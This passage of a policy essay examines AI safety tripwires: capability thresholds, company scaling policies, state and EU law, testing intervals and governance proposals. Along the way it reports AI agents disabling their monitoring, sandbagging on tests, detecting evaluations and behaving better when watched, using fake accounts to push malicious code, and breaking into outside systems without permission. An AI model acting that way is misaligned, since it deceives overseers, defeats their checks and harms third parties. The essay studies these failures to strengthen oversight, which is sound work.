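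The rule against lying has a similar limit. SB 53, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption is fair because engineers will sometimes be wrong, but it means a company that looks less closely for problems runs less risk of lying about them.

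A company may also believe its reports are complete when they aren't. According to Boone, OpenAI said in October it had discovered that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. If agents do this, the company's records may have gaps, and an honest report based on those records will have the same gaps.

### What a clean record is worth

An outsider with no access to a company can establish that it made a promise, when it changed the promise, and whether its account contradicts that of a victim or another company. These checks are useful, but they mostly establish facts about documents. They cannot establish that a test was well run, that a safeguard works or that nothing went wrong.

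Even if a developer reports every serious incident it notices, its silence can be weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 40% chance of one serious incident in a year and notices half of such incidents. Out of 100 such years, 40 would contain an incident and the developer would report 20 of them, leaving 80 years without a report. An incident would have gone unreported in 20 of those 80 years, or 25%. If the developer noticed 90% of incidents instead, only 4 of the 64 years without a report would contain an incident, or about 6%.

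The value of a clean record depends on how well the developer detects violations, and no disclosure rule now in force requires a company to measure that. An assessor inside the company could measure it by staging 20 harmless violations, with the agreement of a few senior people, and counting how many the company's monitors caught. If they caught 12, readers would know to be cautious when the company reported no violations. The detection rate for real violations would probably be lower than 60%, since they may be harder to spot than staged ones.

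## How a tripwire is specified

A company that promises to hold back dangerous models has not set a tripwire if it can decide later what counts as dangerous. A complete tripwire has eight parts:

- the harm that people fear;
- the capability that would make this harm much more likely;
- the test that stands in for the capability, since nobody can safely try the real thing;
- the score that counts as a positive result;
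- the times at which the developer must run the test;
- the response to a positive result;
- the person who must order the response;
- the conditions for lifting it.

If one part of a tripwire is vague, the other parts can be ineffective. For example, a demanding test achieves little if the developer runs it only after release, and a clear score has no effect if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

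Developers began publishing rules of this kind in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky had worked on the basic idea with METR that year, and in 2024 he wrote two papers on how to design a tripwire and where to put one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Even so, he argued that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

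### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's first paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes *if-then commitments*. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule, because it requires little more than testing unless the capability arrives. Someone who expects the capability next year can therefore expect the safeguards next year too.

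The worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have this expertise, and very few of them want to misuse it, but anyone with access to such a model would in effect have an adviser. The tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

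Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model. Such a developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, because it could otherwise end up with a model it was not allowed to store.

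The ideal test would compare how well novices could make a weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody could responsibly run it. Volunteers could instead attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that cannot answer these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, so a failure is reassuring. A pass is much harder to interpret, because answering questions is far easier than guiding someone through a long project.

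Testers can also underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, so testers have to try hard to bring out its best performance. It may also do well only because it memorised similar tasks during training.

Karnofsky thought tripwires work best when the main concern is a few large disasters and prevention is possible. They are less suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents, which may be easier to notice and correct as it happens.

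### Six candidate capabilities

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing a tripwire. The capability should have a plausible way of causing harm and some chance of emerging fairly soon. The safeguards should be difficult to prepare, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away. The capability should also have a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, since early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew that large.

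The last criterion is that the description should help testers design a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes, no better test remains to show that it is safe, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume that the model may well have the dangerous capability.

| Capability | Level that sets off the tripwire | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a novice on chemical or biological weapons | As effective as a human expert | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
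| Improving a state's chemical or biological weapons programme | A moderately resourced state matches a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
| Persuasion | Far more people persuaded per dollar than with professional methods | Volunteers see either AI-based or traditional persuasion, and researchers compare the effects |
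| General cyber operations | A moderately resourced state matches the best intelligence services | Professionals attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Dramatically faster discovery of valuable new flaws | Security researchers measure how much faster they work with the model |
| AI research and development | The model does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

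The fixed dates in the table matter because if testers compared models with the latest tools, each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and many small increases could add up to a large risk without setting off the tripwire.

Karnofsky offered these as starting points and thought the case for some was stronger than for others. He thought a biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage. He considered the cyber cases weaker, partly because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. The worst recent cyberattack he cited, NotPetya in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

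For AI research, the concern was that a model able to replace a few hundred top researchers could do the work of hundreds of thousands, and so bring on the other risks sooner. For persuasion, the best response might even be to let everyone use the model, because a ban could mean that only people willing to break the rules would use it.

### The problem with a fixed response

Anthropic once had a rule close to Karnofsky's. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The rule came with a promise to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, in a rewrite of the policy that Karnofsky led.

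Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes two main problems with tripwires. The first is that if a positive result would force a company to stop while its rivals carried on, its staff come under great pressure to find that the model has not crossed the line. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. The second is a "grey zone" in which the evidence doesn't establish whether the risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

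Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky's reasons show why a company might regret such a promise, but they are mainly reasons not to ask one company to stop alone. A legal tripwire would also bind the company's domestic competitors, and an outside tester would have less reason than the company to find the model safe.

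Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be inconclusive. This is a problem for laws too, so a tripwire has to specify what happens in that case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not "rule out" that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. A law could use similar wording, so that the tripwire is triggered when the developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, without anyone having to prove that it is above.

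### Early warnings and safety margins

A tripwire that goes off only when a model is already dangerous leaves the developer no time to prepare. The early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement therefore set a lower level at which the developer begins heavier testing and the safety case. IDAIS presented these thresholds as a way to build on companies' existing policies and make those policies more consistent.

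Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin. The company would test a model each time its *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computation, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests positive at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If the danger began at 6 × 10^26, the tests would turn positive at 10^26. A model tested at 0.9 × 10^26 would pass, then fail its next test at 3.6 × 10^26, still well short of the danger.

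The calculation works only if someone knows how capability grows with compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because nobody could predict this confidently enough. It also extended the time limit between tests from three months to six, explaining that its latest tests had finished three days late and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. A longer interval can produce better tests, but it also leaves more time for a model to cross the threshold unnoticed.

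Other frameworks use named levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. But a commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical levels, which left those tripwires incomplete.

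Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has critical capability levels, and in April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and protection when a risk becomes significant but not yet critical.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, uses a similar pair of levels, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable limits. A developer strengthens its safeguards and controls deployment beyond a yellow line, and suspends development or deployment beyond a red line. Researchers in China and companies in the West have arrived at much the same structure, which would make a common format easier to agree on than common scores.

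METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in 12 company policies, on how often to test in nine, and on when to halt development in only eight. Anthropic is one of the eight, but it now promises a delay only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

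### Tiers that developers write themselves

The text of the EU Code that Zacherl publishes requires a developer's risk tiers to be measurable and to refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so that there is always another tier to watch for. The developer must also allow a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that users get around.

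Between full assessments, the developer runs quicker tests at *trigger points* that it chooses, such as a date, an amount of compute or a wider release. If the developer finds that a risk is unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must fix the problem before proceeding. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

This is a real duty to stop, and the American state laws have no equivalent. But the developer defines the tiers, chooses the margin and decides which risks are acceptable, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could comply and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

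Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard it is to write a measurable threshold. The version in force since July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, despite the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos.

The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the latest version, the second test is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower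 without it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The sabotage threshold works differently because it depends partly on how people use a model. The same model might be below the threshold as a public chatbot but above it when it helps train its successor and has access to the company's most sensitive systems. A developer that tests a model only before release would miss that change.

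### Tripwires set off by events

Some dangers appear in a model's behaviour regardless of its test scores. An event tripwire could go off when someone steals the weights, when an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, or when a model disables its monitors. This avoids disputes about whether a test predicts real behaviour.

The fastest tripwires respond automatically. The signatories in Venice proposed software that would check whether the assumptions behind a model's safety case still held, and would safely shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions the case covered. In a hacking test, similar software could disconnect an agent as soon as it contacted a machine outside the practice network, before any engineer had read the alert.

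Under current rules, events trigger weaker responses. After a serious incident or near miss, the EU Code requires a developer to stop only if the developer's own reassessment finds the risk unacceptable, and the three American states require only a report.

An event tripwire also depends on someone or something noticing the event. OpenAI failed to notice when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Automatic monitoring might have helped, but only if it ran where the agents could not disable it.

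### Capability or estimated risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much harm it is likely to cause, given the safeguards, attackers and defenders involved. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds, at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 criminal groups a year would try to use a model to attack a large company. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 2% with it, and a successful attack causes $200 million in damage. If the safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting help, the other 50 carry out, on average, 0.95 extra successful attacks a year (50 × 1.9%), which adds $190 million in expected annual damage. If the safeguards stop only 80%, the model adds $760 million.

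With a limit of $500 million a year, the developer could release the model in the first case but not in the second, although its capability is the same in both. A risk threshold is attractive because it rewards good safeguards and measures what people care about. But the damage estimate depends on guesses. If there were 5,000 criminal groups, the damage in the first case would be $950 million, and a company that wanted to release its model would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

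Capability is easier to test than risk and harder to dispute, so it makes a better trigger. Risk estimates are more useful for deciding where to set the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough to lift the response. The EU Code roughly follows this division. It bases its tiers on capabilities but also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it accepts "moderate" as an estimate.

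### A complete tripwire for cyberattacks

The table gives a full tripwire for Heron 4, the unreleased model from the invented company Larkfield AI. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Larkfield's rule |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, power or water, or causes over $1 billion in damage |
| Capability | The model can break into half of all well-defended company networks without expert help |
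| Test | Outside testers remove the safeguards, give the model good tools and set it against 20 closed practice networks that Larkfield has never seen |
| Score | The model breaks into six or more, or the testers cannot rely on the result |
| Timing | Each time effective compute doubles during training, before any internal use or release, and every three months afterwards |
| Response | Within 24 hours, Larkfield stops training and internal use, disconnects the model from the internet, limits access to the weights to staff working on safeguards, and informs the state |
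| Person | The chief safety officer or a named deputy, whom the chief executive cannot overrule |
| Lifting | An outside team spends 30 days attacking the new safeguards and finds no reliable way past them, an assessor confirms that the weights are secure, and the state gets both reports 14 days before the restrictions end |

The passing score is six because chance can greatly affect the result of a test on only 20 networks. If Heron 4 could break into half of such networks, and each attempt were independent, it would still score below ten about 41% of the time, so a passing score of ten would often miss a dangerous model. It would score below six only about 2% of the time. The lower passing score causes more false alarms, because a model that could break into only a fifth of such networks would score six or more about 20% of the time. Using more networks would reduce both kinds of error,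 but they cost money to build.

The clause on unreliable results covers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI was still developing evaluations for sandbagging when it updated its framework in 2025. Larkfield could also add an event trigger that would start the response immediately if Heron 4 entered any outside system without permission.

Even a well-run test differs from a real attack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce targets such as classified networks, and that testers should not attempt this after recent containment failures. Testers should therefore explain what their scores leave out.

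The condition for lifting restrictions largely determines how much power the state has. Here officials receive the reports but cannot keep the restrictions in place. If Larkfield needed their approval to lift them, the tripwire would become a licensing rule for any model that set it off.

### The blanks in the law

Most laws fill in only a few of these parts and leave the developer to choose the rest.

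| Part | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Set by law | Some risks set by the Code, others identified by the developer |
| Capability | Developer decides | Developer decides, in measurable tiers |
| Test | Developer decides | Developer decides, but must use state-of-the-art methods |
| Score | Developer decides | Developer decides, with a safety margin |
| Timing | Mostly left to the developer | Full assessment before release, with earlier trigger points chosen by the developer |
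| Response | Developer decides | No going ahead while the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| Person | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Lifting | Developer decides | A new assessment by the developer finds the risk acceptable |

The FRONTIER Act bill specifies who would use its emergency power, how and for how long, but it does not specify a test or score that would show an imminent catastrophic risk.

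Legislators have a reason to leave tests and scores open. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments, and guessed that practices might be mature enough to regulate in about two years. Two years later, Anthropic still says it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

A common minimum could set the other parts without better science. It could require testing before internal use, a named person with the power to stop a model, a halt to release while a result is in doubt, and notice to the authorities before a developer lifts its restrictions. A technical body could set the tests and scores separately and revise them every year. It would have to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail them.

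## Whether tripwires go off in time and are obeyed

Larkfield's rule for Heron 4 fails if the test misses a dangerous ability or finds it too late, or if the company ignores a correct result. Developers have been publishing tripwires since 2023, so there is now some evidence on both problems.

### Tests that miss the danger

A *false negative* is a result that puts a model below a threshold when it is above it. Some come from bad luck or half-hearted testing, and testers can reduce these with more tasks and more effort. False negatives are harder to correct for when a model can recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently as a result.

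The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined one model before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it respects a restriction that gets in the way of its task. A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. But the testers had very few chances to see how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. OpenAI has noticed the same ability in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

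There is less evidence on how much awareness changes behaviour. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one small experiment. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a staged task. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

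If a tester runs such a task ten times, a model that cheats 34% of the time has about a 2% chance of never cheating, while one that cheats 7% of the time has about a 48% chance. The tester would therefore often report a clean result for a model that cheats 7% of the time in tests but 34% of the time in real work. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

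*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that estimate to know how much to discount a good result.

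In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. Anthropic and AISI, both of which have access to the models, disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

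A model's belief that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. A tripwire could follow the same rule. A result that set it off would count whatever the model believed, while a result that did not would need support from monitoring of the model's ordinary use.

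Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem, because a model would have to hide what it can do to fool them. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in December 2025 that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but saw no evidence that they did so unprompted. That finding is a year old, which is a long time given how quickly models change.

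One check is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This check depends on the written reasoning fairly reflecting what the model is doing. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reporting more recent AISI tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

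### How much warning a tripwire gives

METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

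If a capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly tests and tenfold between annual ones. A tripwire set at half the dangerous level leaves one doubling, so it gives 3.6 months' warning, compared with seven months at the older rate.

But the full 3.6 months is available only if someone is testing all the time. A model could cross the tripwire the day after a quarterly test, and by the next test only about 18 days would be left. The table shows the worst case for different testing intervals, and how low the tripwire would have to be to guarantee three months' warning.

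| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Shortest warning from a tripwire at half the dangerous level | Level needed for three months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 2.6 months | 46% of the dangerous level |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 0.6 months | 31% |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | None | 18% |
| One year | 10-fold | None | 6% |

In 2024, Anthropic set a limit of six months between tests because it decided that three months was too rushed. With that interval, a model could be well past the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

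Progress also comes in jumps, because each new model can be much better than the last. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a forecast from mid-January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If danger had begun at 12 hours and the tripwire had been at six, the old model would not have set it off and the new one would already have been dangerous. Tests during training would help, since they can catch a model after it crosses the tripwire but before it becomes dangerous.

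The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR had few long tasks, and at the start of 2026 it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost a million dollars. That is a lot for a non-profit but very little for a frontier developer, so a state could reasonably charge developers for it. METR has since added harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

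A time horizon is only an indirect measure of danger. It mostly measures software work, and a model that writes excellent software might give poor advice on growing a virus. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also finds that some tenfold increases are harder than others. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The arithmetic of warning times applies to any measure that grows steadily, but the doubling time for help with weapons or for sabotage may be quite different from 3.6 months.

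Tripwires based on benchmarks can also go off too early. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger, but a company that has had several false alarms will find it easier to dismiss the next alarm.

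### An unclear result at Anthropic

The best test of whether outsiders can tell if a model has crossed a threshold came in October 2026, when METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had unusually good access to the company. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is reached when AI has probably doubled the rate of progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. Even if they match, whether the policy's threshold has been crossed depends on how much of the extra progress came from AI. If AI caused 60% of it, AI alone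 raised the rate 1.6-fold on the central estimate, which is below the threshold, but 2.2-fold at the top of the range, which is above it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. Readers outside the company therefore cannot judge for themselves whether it has crossed the line.

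An event tripwire that held back any model after an unauthorised break-in would have had a different problem, because Anthropic did not know about the break-in in time. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, and the model was already on the market by early March. Anthropic explains that it had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

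### What companies did when capabilities jumped

The clearest case of restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in hacking and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Seven months is nearly twice the warning that a tripwire set at half the dangerous level would give if hacking ability doubled as fast as METR's time horizons.

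On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The episode shows that a company can hold back a finished product from most customers, at some cost to itself. But Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no tripwire went off. The company itself decided when to start the restriction and when the safeguards were good enough to end it.

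Anthropic slowed down again in November 2026. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

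Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would slow the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. Both can be right, because a company can lose customers when its product is late, but its researchers keep working during the delay and can use their results as soon as training starts.

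The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does.

No threshold set off the training delay either. Amodei said there had been no incident or credible concern about one, and that the company had decided to require a higher standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which does not define that standard in measurable terms. One reader of the post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs, when the company uses its chips for later stages of training. The public cannot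 tell, though METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to.

### The charge that the lines keep moving

Critics accuse companies of moving their thresholds as models get close to them. In one version of the argument, a careful person in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if a system ever deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. On this view, companies should behave as though they had made such promises. They should pause until safety researchers agree on the right precautions, and resume only once those are in place. Borderline cases should count too, because companies should stop when a system looks as if it might be dangerous.

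The usual reply is that people set the early tripwires in the wrong places. Anyone writing in 2020 had to guess which abilities would be dangerous, and many guessed poorly. A model that could answer expert questions about viruses once seemed likely to be seriously dangerous in a novice's hands. Models can now answer many such questions, yet Anthropic's evidence on weapons misuse remained in the grey zone that Karnofsky described. If the company had stopped all development when it strengthened its protections in 2025, it would have given up a great deal for an uncertain benefit.

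This is a good defence for moving a line based on an exam score, which was always an indirect sign of danger, but a much weaker one for moving a line based on behaviour. When an AI agent breaks into a real company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the harm has already begun, and it is hard to argue that a rule against it was badly placed. Any company that dislikes a test result can also use this defence, so outsiders need to look at which changes companies made.

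Anthropic dropped its numerical safety margin in 2024 and its promise to pause in February 2026. In July it narrowed its threshold for automated research, during the period when METR later found research speeding up. The timing fits the critics' account, although Anthropic had also found the old definition hard to apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's tracked levels tightened its framework in one respect, but the Future of Life Institute found that all three companies, among others, had retreated from promises to pause.

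Companies have therefore kept, and sometimes extended, their duties to test and protect models, while loosening their promises to stop. We would expect this if they obey tripwires more readily when the response requires little sacrifice.

### What a legal duty would change

A law could make it more expensive to ignore a tripwire, as well as binding a company's domestic rivals. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $300 million in sales by holding a model back for six weeks. If its own framework required the delay and it released the model anyway, California could fine it at most $1 million, so it would still make more money by releasing the model. The maximum EU fine, at 3% of turnover, would be $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a company that defied an emergency order for those six weeks could owe up to $420 million, but an official would have to issue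 the order first.

Legislators could also stop companies from changing a threshold at the last moment. The American state laws allow companies 30 days to publish a weaker framework. Legislators could instead require notice before a change and apply the new threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun. The company would then have to finish testing its current model against the old threshold, but could argue publicly that the threshold was wrong.

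A law can settle in advance who has the burden of proof when a result is unclear. If a developer had to show that it was below a threshold, the research tripwire at Anthropic would probably have gone off in November 2026, because METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it. The tripwire probably would not have gone off if an official had to prove that the company was above the threshold.

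Regulators would come under pressure as well. Congress has raised or suspended the federal debt limit dozens of times as borrowing approached it, because enforcing it looked worse. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar if companies must persuade auditors that each model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decisions would rest on contested judgement, and companies would carry on with the auditors' approval. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still wants governments to be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public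 against benefits to themselves.

One way to reduce the pressure is to attach a modest, automatic response to an early threshold and reserve the power to stop a model for a later threshold. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The agency would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, but it would not have to prove that they are dangerous. It would also need someone inside the company to check that researchers were not using the model, because they could do so for weeks without any customer noticing.

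## Whether states would adopt and keep a common minimum

A national law can bind a company and its domestic rivals to a tripwire, but foreign developers can continue their work. In autumn 2026, governments published two joint texts on frontier AI that could have started to close this gap. Neither text creates a register, names a threshold or sets a penalty, and the United States and China signed neither.

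### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN's annual meetings. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

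The signatories wanted companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

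The Call includes disclosure but not registration. The proposed institution's tripwire is unfinished, since it has no specified threshold and would trigger only a meeting. A meeting could still be useful if it brought rivals together before an accident. But without a register or a duty to share test results, the institution would depend on the developer's government to tell it that a model had crossed a threshold.

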